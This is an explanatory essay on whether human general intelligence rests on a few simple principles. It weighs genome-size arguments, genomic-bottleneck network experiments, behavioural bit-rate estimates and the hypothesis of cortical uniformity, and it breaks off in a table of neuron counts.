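# Is human intelligence simpler than it appears? The evidence from neuroscience and from the evolution of the visual cortex

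## The claim and what "simple" can mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across nearly all the domains that humans can. Researchers have long disagreed about what in the brain produces it. On one view, a few mechanisms, perhaps a single learning procedure, account for language, mathematics, perception and planning, and human thought is varied because people learn about a varied world. On the other view, the brain is a collection of many specialised mechanisms, each with its own evolutionary history, and no short account of the whole exists. Goyal and Bengio (2020) argue in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* that if a few principles explain human and animal intelligence, rather than an encyclopedic list of heuristics, it would be easier both to explain a mind and to build one.

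### One algorithm or many

The Dish's *Algorithm Intelligence* (2013) excerpts a profile from the magazine Wired in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng recalled the early days of artificial intelligence (AI). The prevailing opinion then was that human intelligence came from thousands of simple agents working together, so engineers believed they would have to write thousands of separate modules, one for language, another for speech, and so on. Ng contrasted this with a newer theory that human intelligence stems from a single algorithm. The theory drew on experiments in which researchers redirected signals from an animal's eyes into brain tissue that normally handles hearing or touch, and the tissue came to respond to sight. Ng has also described the idea more loosely, as one learning algorithm or a small handful, and has said that he does not know whether it is true.

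Manuel Brenner, a particle physicist who became a theoretical neuroscientist, defended a similar view in a 2019 essay, "Why Intelligence might be simpler than we think". Mind Matters' *A Neuroscientist on Why We Can Build Human-like Brains* quotes the essay at length to dispute it. Brenner notes that the human genome is small compared with the number of connections in the adult brain, and infers that the brain's blueprint must be far simpler than the finished organ. He adds that most brain regions can take over tasks from other regions, which suggests common design principles. Following the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he takes the main principle to be pattern recognition, in which strokes make up letters, letters make up words, and words eventually make up a story. Brenner concedes that stacking pattern recognisers will not by itself produce a robot that reasons like a person. He ends by suggesting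 that since blind evolution produced intelligence, engineers may well do the same.

Mind Matters, an outlet that defends human exceptionalism, replies that Brenner assumes the brain works this way without proving it. That is a fair objection to the claim about pattern recognition. The argument from evolution is separate, and its stronger form rests on repeated evolution instead of a single success.

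Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic statement of the opposite view in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Its *Prologue* proposes a mind built from many small processes, called agents, each mindless on its own. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky asks what makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." In his view, intelligence comes from diversity. People have several ways of reaching each goal and several viewpoints to switch between. They also carry machinery left over from fish, amphibians and reptiles, remember how their methods fail, and inherit other people's methods through culture. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes the biological side of this view, in which hundreds of millions of years of evolution produced thousands of specialised subsystems.

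However, people acquire much of what is on Minsky's list after birth, and someone who believes in a single learning algorithm can accept all of that diversity as the algorithm's output. The disagreement is about the machinery present before learning begins. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone, a neuroscientist, thought Minsky's book consistent with a small number of developmental and learning principles that build on one another in complicated ways. He would still call the number small if 20 or 30 basic processes underlay intelligence, because neuroscientists could hope to understand every one of them and how they interact. A critic of the single algorithm can therefore propose a few dozen processes rather than the thousands in Minsky's society.

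The clearest even-handed treatment is *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the physicist Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Nielsen starts with an example from astronomy. In the sixteenth century it would have been foolishly optimistic to expect one set of principles to explain planets, comets and stars, but in the seventeenth Newton found one that explained the tides as well. Looking complex is therefore weak evidence of being complex, although a list of science's successes leaves out whatever no simple theory has explained. Nielsen grants that intelligence may equally consist of many distinct mechanisms that evolved in response to many different pressures. He cites the modest genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, and an experiment on rewired ferrets, as evidence for simplicity. He also considers behaviours common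 to all cultures, and the finding that particular functions sit in similar places in everyone's brain, as evidence against it. He does not find this evidence compelling, since different brain regions could arise from common principles, much as the different motions of comets and planets arise from gravity.

Nielsen leans towards a simple algorithm, mainly because researchers who act on such a hope discover more than pessimists do. That is a reason to pursue the idea, and he does not offer it as evidence that the idea is true. He rejects the most optimistic form of the claim. He does not expect anyone ever to write an AI program of up to a thousand lines, and he thinks the field will need many powerful ideas. His limit concerns program length, which is only one of the things people mean when they call intelligence simple.

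### Four senses of "simple"

A thing is short to specify if its description length, the number of bits in its shortest full specification, is small. It is easy to find if a search, such as natural selection or engineers trying out variations, reaches it in few attempts. It is easy to run if it needs little computation. And it is easy to understand if a person can explain how it produces its results and predict what a change to it would do.

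One small program shows how much these properties can differ. *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) presents a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT. The file contains the whole method: code to process the example texts, the network itself, and a loop that repeatedly corrects the network's errors. According to a summary of the post, the network has 4,192 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training takes about a minute on a laptop, after which the program generates plausible new names. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next character, falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. This loss is a natural logarithm, so the fall is equivalent to going from a random guess among 27 characters to one among about 11.

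The program is short and needs little computation at this size, but a larger version would need more. ChatGPT differs from it in scale and engineering, with billions of parameters, trillions of fragments of training text and further rounds of training. Goyal and Bengio similarly allow that a few principles might govern human intelligence, and that simulating it might still take substantial computation.

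The program was not easy to find either. Karpathy describes it as the culmination of a decade-long effort to strip language models to their essentials, and other researchers first had to invent the parts. Suppose the 200 lines come to 8,000 characters and each character carries one bit of information. There are then 2^8,000 candidate files, or roughly 10^2,408, and a random search would never succeed, even though many different files would do the same job. Searches make progress on such problems when intermediate stages already work a little and each improvement can build on the last, so how easy something is to find depends on these stages as well as on its length.

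A competent programmer can follow all 200 lines without learning how a large network trained this way arrives at a particular answer. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger describes a similar gap in living brains in *The Self-Assembling Brain*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired. The instructions for growing a brain take up very little information and a description of the finished brain would take up a great deal, yet no one can work out the finished brain from the instructions without letting it grow.

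### Learning algorithm and learned content

The contrast between Karpathy's 200 lines and the numbers that training produces appears in every system that learns. An artificial network is a computer model of many simple connected units, and training sets the strengths, or weights, of the connections. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) defines the architecture as the number of units, their distribution and how each responds to its input, and the learning algorithm as the procedure that changes the weights step by step to reduce errors on the training examples. More generally, a learning algorithm is the rule by which a system changes with experience, and the learned content is what the system holds afterward.

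Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, base their argument on the contrast between the fewer than 100 lines of code that define a network that can learn to recognise objects and the millions of weights it has after training. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player following three rules never loses. There is no known short set of rules for playing Go well. Any handful of principles leaves out most of what a strong player knows, and a network that plays well reflects the complexity of the game. Recognising photographs is more like Go. Engineers cannot readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people cannot make sense of even the shrunken versions.

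The reason is that adults know many facts about the world that no general principle yields, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists have a better chance of explaining how the brain learns than of explaining what it has learned. Knowing how the brain learns may be enough for someone who wants to build an intelligent system rather than explain one. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is far easier than understanding it fully. He likens the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network.

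Code is useless without data, so counting only the code may seem like cheating. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether a description of vision must then include all of ImageNet. For judging how hard intelligence is to reproduce, the answer depends on whether the builder can get the data. A builder with access to the same world as a child does not have to specify its contents, though collecting them may be expensive. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the outside world is, so AI researchers should build in only the general methods that can capture that complexity.

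The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had illustrated the underlying idea in *The Psychology of Thinking* with an ant walking home across a beach. The ant angles up a steep dunelet, detours round a pebble, stops, and sets off again. Its track is irregular and hard to describe, but the irregularity comes from the beach. The ant needs a rough sense of where home is and a few habits, such as taking steep slopes at an angle and going round whatever it cannot climb. Another small creature with a home in the same spot might well leave a very similar track. Simon then argues that human beings, viewed as behaving systems, are also quite simple, and that the apparent complexity of their behaviour largely reflects their environment.

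Simon limits this claim to thinking, leaving aside glands and viscera, and he treats a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. This puts nearly all learned content outside the person, so the claim of simplicity covers little more than the learning algorithm and a few fixed limits on thought. He also makes no claim about cells. An ant's biology is complex, but that complexity may be irrelevant to its path.

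The beach does not supply the ant's disposition to go home, though. In a December 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone said he suspects that evolution put much of the brain's complexity into dispositions of this sort. He suggests that the brain trains its areas with many specific signals about what to learn, which vary by area and stage of development. A brain could then combine one short learning algorithm with a long list of innate goals, and an estimate based only on the algorithm would understate the brain's complexity.

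A shared learning algorithm would not make all parts of the brain do the same thing. A single learning rule can produce a huge number of different computations, as it does in artificial networks. In his exchange with Karnofsky, Marblestone thought it most plausible that the areas of the cortex share a way of communicating, less plausible that they share a learning rule, and least plausible that they all process their inputs in the same way from moment to moment.

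### From the eye to the cortex

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells. When it fires, an electrochemical pulse called a spike travels down its output fibre and across junctions called synapses to other neurons, which may also fire if they receive enough input. The brain stores memories largely by forming new synapses and changing the strength of old ones. IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex* reports that the human neocortex has 30 billion neurons, with 1 or 2 percent of them firing at any instant.

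The neocortex, or cortex for short, is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which handles perception, planning and language. It typically has six layers. Anatomists also divide its surface into areas, some of which deal with sight, others with hearing, touch or movement. *How uniform is the neocortex?* describes two ways to interpret this division. The areas may do fundamentally different things, with animals acquiring these capacities over hundreds of millions of years. Or they may all run essentially the same algorithm on different inputs, as the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978, a view called the hypothesis of cortical uniformity. Gary Marcus, Marblestone and Thomas Dean reviewed the question in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) and found no consensus that the cortex repeats a single circuit.

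Vision begins in the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. In mammals, nerve fibres carry signals from the retina to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, which passes them to V1, the first part of the visual cortex to receive them. V1 sends signals to higher visual areas, which also send signals back. Every neuron along the way has a receptive field, which is the part of the visual scene, and the pattern within it, that makes the neuron respond. A typical V1 neuron responds to an edge at a particular angle in one small patch of the scene. Neurons in higher areas respond to larger patches and more complex patterns, up to whole objects and faces.

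Artificial networks for vision follow this arrangement loosely, with units in stages that pass numbers forward. Engineers call the stages layers, but as Marblestone tells Patel, they are more like a series of connected cortical areas than like the six sheets of tissue within one area. A unit also does much less than a neuron. It usually adds up its weighted inputs and applies one fixed function, whereas Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* reports computer simulations at the Hebrew University in which a single human cortical neuron could carry out complex computations, apparently because of its elaborate branching. That result matters mainly for how much computation it takes to run a brain-like system. It adds less to the description length, since a designer who has specified one kind of neuron can repeat it billions of times.

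### The argument from convergence

Brenner's remark that blind evolution produced intelligence has a weakness. Only a species intelligent enough to wonder about its origins can make the remark, so we would observe our own success whether such successes were common or extremely rare. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect. Repeated success would be better evidence. Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, such as wings in birds and bats. Some researchers see it in the visual system, whose cortical part is among the most thoroughly studied regions of the brain. The argument rests on the following chain of premises.

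1. Similar visual systems arose independently in separate lineages.
2. What arises repeatedly is easy to find.
3. The visual cortex is representative of the cortex as a whole.
4. The cortex is what makes general intelligence.
5. So general intelligence is easy to reproduce.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and the following sections test each of them.

Two visual systems may resemble each other because both species inherited the similarity from a common ancestor (a homology), so resemblance alone does not show that they arose independently. In mixed cases, separate lineages built similar structures out of genes and cell types that their ancestor already had. The difficult step would then have happened once, and only the later steps twice. "Easy to find" also depends on the searcher. Natural selection works on vast populations over hundreds of millions of years, and a structure that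 it reached twice in that time might still be too hard for any laboratory to find.

Vision may also be a special case. Images have strong regularities, such as the edges that bound nearly every object, and many animals see well but show no talent for mathematics. A finding about the visual cortex applies to language or planning only if the cortex works in much the same way throughout, so any doubt about cortical uniformity also weakens the argument.

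The role of the cortex in general intelligence is also unsettled. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone describes Byrnes's division of the brain into two systems. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out producing little of use and improves with experience. A steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards that determine what the learning subsystem learns. On this account, people and squirrels have learning subsystems with largely the same structure, but people pick up social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems differ. Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A count of cell types is indirect evidence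 of what the cells do, and Marblestone describes the theory as far from validated in its details. If the theory is right, reproducing the cortex alone would create a powerful learner with nothing to direct its learning.

Even if all its premises hold, the argument supports simplicity in only one of the four senses. A trait with a very long specification can evolve repeatedly if each intermediate stage benefits its bearer, and evolution can miss a short algorithm if there are no such stages. Repeated evolution of visual systems would therefore be evidence that such systems are easy to find. It would not show how many bits it takes to specify one, how much computation it needs or whether anyone could understand it.

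## Counting the information in genes, synapses and behaviour

Genetics can partly answer how many bits it takes to specify a brain. Nearly everything that people inherit biologically comes through the genome, a string of about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four chemical letters, which two bits can specify, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. That information has to cover the whole body, not just the brain.

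A full list of the brain's wiring would be far longer than the genome. The adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Suppose the list gives, for each neuron in turn, the address of every neuron it signals to. Each address takes about 36 bits, since the base-2 logarithm of 86 billion is 36.3. With 100 trillion addresses, the list comes to 3.6 quadrillion bits, about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. Even if neurons connected only to partners among their nearest 1,000 neighbours, each address would need 10 bits, and the list would still be some 160,000 times too long.

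A small animal's genome has room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is about thirty times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

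The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections rather than a list of the connections. These rules can be very short: Shuvaev and colleagues give the example "Connect to your four nearest neighbors", which lays out a grid of any size. Other rules depend on cell-surface molecules that guide growing nerve fibres to their destinations. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) point to the retina, which has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types of neuron. A cell's type determines which cells it connects to, so a change in one gene can alter the circuit in thousands of places.

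### How long the instructions are

The figure of 6.2 billion bits is an upper limit, and Zheng and Meister consider it a vast overestimate because only a small fraction of the bases lie in genes and not every gene is active in the brain. Kurzweil has tried to estimate the useful part. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he removes repeated sequences and arrives at 23 million bytes, which he notes is less than Microsoft Word. In 2010 he gave a slightly different calculation, which the biologist PZ Myers quotes in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil calculated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that the half concerning the brain, 25 million bytes, amounts to a million lines of code.

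Lossless compression programs cannot shrink a single human genome to anywhere near 50 million bytes, so Kurzweil's figure depends on assuming that most of the sequence does nothing important. His final estimate, the number of lines of code, is also too low because he compresses the genome but not the code. If a character of program text carries about one bit and a line has 40 characters, 25 million bytes can hold five million lines.

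In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen reaches a smaller number by counting only what separates people from chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits, and he assumes for the sake of argument that half of these bits concern the brain. That leaves 125 million bits, equivalent to about 25 million English words, or 30 times the King James Bible. Nielsen thinks a group of specialists could understand that much between them. He estimates that a complete map of the brain's connections would take 70 quadrillion bits, about half a billion times as many. This ratio is roughly a thousand times the one worked out above, because he uses ten numbers to describe each connection and counts only a fiftieth of the genome.

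However, 125 million bits would not specify a human brain, because they describe only how the human genome differs from the chimpanzee genome. Chimpanzees also see, remember and solve problems, and the instructions for these abilities lie in the part of the genome that the two species share. Nielsen acknowledges this, but guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the difference. He offers no evidence for this guess beyond sympathy with the usual human view of ourselves.

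Even the smaller estimates leave room for a lot of variety. Karpathy's program is about 8,000 bits, so Kurzweil's 25 million bytes could hold 25,000 different programs of that size, and Nielsen's 125 million bits could hold more than 15,000. Minsky's thousands of specialised subsystems would fit within either estimate. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, but it is large enough to specify either a single learning algorithm or thousands of separate mechanisms.

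### Kurzweil, Myers and what development adds

Myers rejected the first step of Kurzweil's calculation, the claim that the genome contains the brain's design. He argued that the genome is only data and that the program is the development of the organism, during which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long, which he reckoned would count for about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's simulation. Understanding what RHEB does requires knowing how it interacts with several other proteins, and biologists learned about these interactions by experiment because they could not work them out from the sequence.

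Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain from its genome, and had used the genome's size only to rebut the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain repeats its parts on an enormous scale. Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel chip and conclude that operating systems and games contain little information. Myers accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each neuron is also unique, that the differences matter, and that the genome does not specify them.

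The comparison with a chip is less damaging than Myers thought. A chip's size doesn't limit its software because programmers write the software and load it from outside. The human equivalent of software is learned content, which the genome was never supposed to limit. Interactions among cells add no information if they unfold in the same way every time, because the rules and starting conditions already fully describe the result, however intricate it looks. Only chance and the outside world can add bits. Identical twins have similar abilities even though their brains are wired differently in detail, so most of what chance adds is probably not essential to intelligence.

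Myers had a stronger case about the cell that reads the genome. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* makes the point more generally, treating genomic "encoding" as a metaphor because even making a protein requires the right conditions outside the genome, and outside factors may change the course of development without any change in the genes. The length of a description always depends on the language it is written in. A theorem limits the difference, because translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translating program. For a genome, that program would be a simulation of a living cell and its surroundings.

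The cell's machinery probably adds little information about intelligence in particular, since yeasts and oak trees read their genomes with much the same machinery. The bigger difficulty is simulating the brain's growth. A simulation based on the laws of physics might be a short program, because the laws are short, but following every molecule would take an impossible amount of computation. Engineers would have to write some other program that produces the same abilities with less computation, and they cannot infer from the length of the genome how long that program would be or how hard it would be to find.

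### Inborn skills and the genomic bottleneck

Many animals can do difficult things before they have had time to learn them. Spiders build webs soon after birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions mice that respond to looming shapes, newly hatched turtles that head for the sea, and human fetuses that recognise face-like objects in the womb. The instructions for such skills have to fit into the genome along with everything else it encodes.

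In *A critique of pure learning*, Anthony Zador (2019), a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues from such cases that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. He says animals are born with highly structured connections that let them learn quickly. Because this wiring is too complex to list, the genome has to encode it in compressed form, a constraint he calls the genomic bottleneck. If Zador is right, a newborn brain may contain many particular skills and fears in compressed form, and not just the general learning procedure that people often infer from the small genome. Marblestone's long list of innate goals, if it exists, would have to fit within the same number of bits.

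Other researchers put more emphasis on learning. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that the tighter the bottleneck, the more an animal will have to learn after birth, and the more its brain will rely on reusable modules instead of circuits for single tasks. We cannot decide between this emphasis and Zador's from the numbers alone.

Shuvaev, Zador and their colleagues then tested whether a small "genome" could specify a network that works from the start. They used two artificial networks. The first represented the brain and had 636,010 parameters, and its task was to recognise handwritten digits. The second represented the genome and had 1,973 parameters. Each neuron in the brain network had a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that mark real cells. The genome network took the labels of two neurons and produced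 the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the whole brain network by running through all the pairs.

The researchers trained the brain network briefly on images, trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting connections, and used its output as the brain network's next starting point. After 500 rounds at 322-fold compression, a freshly generated brain network recognised 94 percent of new digits with no training of its own, compared with 98 percent for a fully trained network and 10 percent for guessing. At 1,038-fold compression, the network still recognised 79 percent before any training. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, performance fell to chance, so the genome network had captured a particular arrangement of connections and not merely a suitable range of strengths.

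The method also worked on harder tasks. A network for sorting colour photographs into ten categories started at 76 percent accuracy after 92-fold compression, compared with 89 percent when fully trained. A network that plays the video game BeamRider kept nearly all of its skill after about 3,500-fold compression. That is still far below the 600,000-fold difference in size between a list of the brain's synapses and the human genome. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their scheme should compress large networks much further, because the labels need only grow with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but they did not test any network near the size of a brain. The method also succeeded partly because the original networks had more weights than they needed. Engineers can often delete 90 percent of the weights in such networks with little loss in performance.

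Finding the 1,973 numbers took hundreds of rounds of training on labelled images, and each round fed what the brain network had learned straight back into the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that natural selection cannot feed learning back in this way. The compressed photograph network started from a higher score than an ordinary one but then improved at the same rate, which does not support Zador's claim that inborn structure makes learning rapid.

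The researchers also tried moving networks to new tasks. When they used a genome network trained on digits to set up a network for pictures of clothing, that network learned slightly more slowly than one that started from nothing. With photographs, the outcome depended on the layer. The first two layers of the compressed network helped another network learn to read house numbers, and did so better than the same layers copied without compression, but the last two layers slowed it down. Short rules had captured general features of images in the early layers and details of one task in the late ones. Shuvaev and colleagues note a parallel in animals, whose early visual areas are similar across species while higher areas are more specialised. If brains resemble these networks in this respect, early vision is unusually compressible and a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

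Later work has extended the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome specifies only the probabilities of different connection strengths, because real development involves chance. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a network from copies of one module and used a small generator network to produce the connections from each module to the next. The network received a stream of ones and zeros and had to report whether the last few digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Adding modules let it handle longer stretches. When the researchers trained the connections directly, the number of parameters grew in proportion to the length of the stretch. With the generator, it hardly grew, and networks with small modules also tolerated random disturbances better. The task suits the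 method, however, because each extra digit requires the same step as the one before. This repetition lets a short rule build a large network, but much of what people know about the world lacks it.

### Ten bits per second

The genome limits what a person starts with. Zheng and Meister estimated in *Neuron* that information passes through a person at about 10 bits per second during behaviour.

Their method measures how uncertain an observer would be about a person's next action. If A is the set of possible actions and each action a has probability p(a), the uncertainty, or entropy, is

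H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

Some of this variation has nothing to do with the task, so they subtract H(A|C), the uncertainty an observer still has after knowing the whole context C, including the task and everything the person has done so far. The information in the behaviour is I = H(A) − H(A|C). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist, who adds information by pressing a different key but not by pressing the same key slightly harder.

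A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Since fingers might be the limiting factor, Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder inspected one for roughly 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised binary digits for five minutes took in about 5. Their table also has higher figures, including 39 for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude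 estimate, and it covers only tasks with a definite right answer.

The senses take in far more information than the ten bits per second of behaviour. A single cone, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister divide a billion bits per second of sensory input by ten for behaviour and get a ratio of 100 million, which they suggest may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. The ratio is smaller at the optic nerve, because the retina compresses the signal before sending it on. They estimate that the nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a lower figure of about 10 million, which other researchers scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. That is still a million times the rate of behaviour.

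In a comment summarised by Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski make the main published objection, that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of the body, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks. Zador went further in Scientific American, suggesting that no amount of neural engineering may be able to get round the limit on conscious thought.

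The estimate also suggests a limit on how much of the brain's wiring experience could supply. A person who absorbed 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would acquire about 30 billion bits, or five times the raw capacity of the genome. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) reports an older estimate by the physicist Rolf Landauer of about 2 billion bits in a lifetime, after forgetting. Even the larger figure, added to the whole genome, is only about a hundred-thousandth of the 3.6 quadrillion bits in the list of synapses. If both limits are right, nearly all the detail in the list is redundant or accidental, and reproducing a person's abilities would not require copying it.

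But people may learn much more than they can report. At a billion bits per second, the senses would deliver 3.6 quadrillion bits in about six weeks. Zheng and Meister think very little of that leaves a trace, and give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a world in which the orientations of edges spanned about 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue the same for other broad statistics of images, such as the distribution of colours. But these statistics do not include what particular objects, such as bicycles, look like. Judging by how large image-recognition networks remain even after engineers shrink them, learning to recognise objects must take many more bits than the kittens needed, even if the total stays well below the lifetime limit.

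A low output rate is weak evidence that the machinery producing it is simple. The answer to a yes-or-no question is one bit, whether it takes a moment's thought or years of mathematics. A beginner and a grandmaster choosing among 32 legal chess moves each produce at most five bits. AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses 650,000 units to produce about 10 bits per picture.

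Zheng and Meister note that a patch of cortex a few millimetres across has as many neurons as AlexNet has units, and that a model of simple decision-making needs only 2,000. They therefore cannot explain why the prefrontal cortex, the front region that handles planning and decisions, needs about a billion. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Markus Meister suggests that the neurons may be there to switch rapidly between tasks. A driver looks from the mirror to the speedometer to the road, and each glance requires a different 10 bits. Making tea involves 45 brief subtasks. In *Neuron*, Zheng and Meister speculate that the prefrontal cortex contains thousands of small modules, each for one such task.

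The slow part of the brain would then be a collection of many specialised parts, though they might all be copies of one circuit that had learned different things. Zheng and Meister are puzzled that the visual cortex and the prefrontal cortex have much the same types of cells in much the same arrangement, even though the visual cortex processes a vast stream of data in parallel and the prefrontal cortex seems to handle one thing at a time.

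## Anatomy and how far the cortex repeats one circuit

Vernon Mountcastle based his hypothesis of cortical uniformity on the kind of likeness that puzzles Zheng and Meister, between visual and prefrontal cortex. Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University, recorded from the touch areas of cats in the 1950s and found that vertically stacked neurons responded to the same patch of skin and the same kind of stimulation. In a 1978 essay, "An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function", he argued that the whole neocortex consists of such columns. The smallest, the minicolumn, is a chain of roughly 100 neurons running through the layers of the cortex. Mountcastle thought that every column does essentially the same thing to its input, so an area is visual or motor only because of where its signals come from and where they go. The cortex could then expand during evolution by adding columns,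 without needing a new kind of tissue for each new ability.

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer before turning to neuroscience, built a theory of intelligence on this idea in *On Intelligence* (2004). In his account, the shared algorithm memorises sequences of patterns and predicts what will come next. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he proposed that each column also learns models of whole objects. He estimates that the human cortex has about 150,000 large columns, each containing several hundred minicolumns. When a finger moves over a coffee cup, the column that receives its signals tracks where the finger is on the cup and learns what the finger feels there. Many columns do this at once, and something like a vote among them identifies the object. Hawkins suggests that abstract thought uses the same method, with positions in a space of ideas instead of positions on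 a cup. If he is right, a specification of one column would be most of the specification of the cortex.

Both men claim that cortical tissue has the same plan everywhere and that it performs the same computation everywhere. Anatomists can check the first claim by examining cells and connections, but they can only infer the second.

### The standard circuit

Anatomists number the six layers of the cortex from the surface down. *The neocortical circuit* (Harris and Shepherd, 2015) traces the route of signals through them, mostly using experiments in rats and mice. In a sensory area, the main signal from the thalamus arrives in layer 4. Neurons there pass it up to layers 2 and 3 and down to layer 5, and receive little in return. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 combine it with signals from elsewhere in the cortex. They send the result to other cortical areas, including some in the opposite hemisphere,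 and down to layer 5.

The last stage is a group of large neurons in the lower part of layer 5. These collect signals from several layers, send few back, and extend long fibres out of the cortex. In the motor cortex many of these fibres run to the spinal cord, and in the visual cortex many run to a part of the midbrain that helps direct the eyes. Cells in layer 6 send signals back to the thalamus and may adjust how strongly later input comes through. Harris and Shepherd regard the role of these cells as largely a mystery, because most of them stay almost silent whatever the animal is doing.

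Signals tend to follow this order but do not have to. Every class of neuron receives some input from outside the area, and the large layer 5 cells can fire on thalamic input alone.

About 80 percent of cortical neurons are excitatory, meaning they make other neurons more likely to fire. The rest are inhibitory and make other neurons less likely to fire. One inhibitory class, the parvalbumin cells, receives the same thalamic signal as layer 4 and silences the excitatory neurons a moment later. The excitatory neurons therefore have only a brief window in which to fire, which keeps their timing precise. Somatostatin cells inhibit the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. VIP cells mainly inhibit other inhibitory cells, so when they fire, the excitatory neurons become more active. VIP cells receive strong input from higher areas, so those areas can increase a lower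 area's activity through them.

The diagram shows which classes of cell connect, but very little about which individual cells do. Harris and Shepherd report that a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex contains about 100,000 neurons and about a billion synapses. That many neurons could form 10 billion ordered pairs. By one estimate, more than half of the synapses belong to fibres from outside, and a connected pair usually has four or five synapses. So only about 1 percent of the possible pairs connect.

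The first version of the circuit came from recordings in cat V1. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* explains that the circuit appealed to researchers partly because it does not require boundaries between columns, which most of the cortex lacks. The paper leaves open whether the circuit is valid across species. Neuron counts soon showed that V1 was also an awkward place to start.

### Counting neurons

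If the cortex consists of copies of one column, patches of equal area on its surface should have about the same number of neurons beneath them. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, tested this in five species. They cut the preserved cortex into slices 25 micrometres thick, stained the cells, and counted every neuron in 30-micrometre-wide strips running from the surface to the white matter. Their average counts per strip for four of the six cortical areas they studied were as follows.

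| Species | Motor | Frontal | Temporal | V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 109 | 111 | 111 | 112 |
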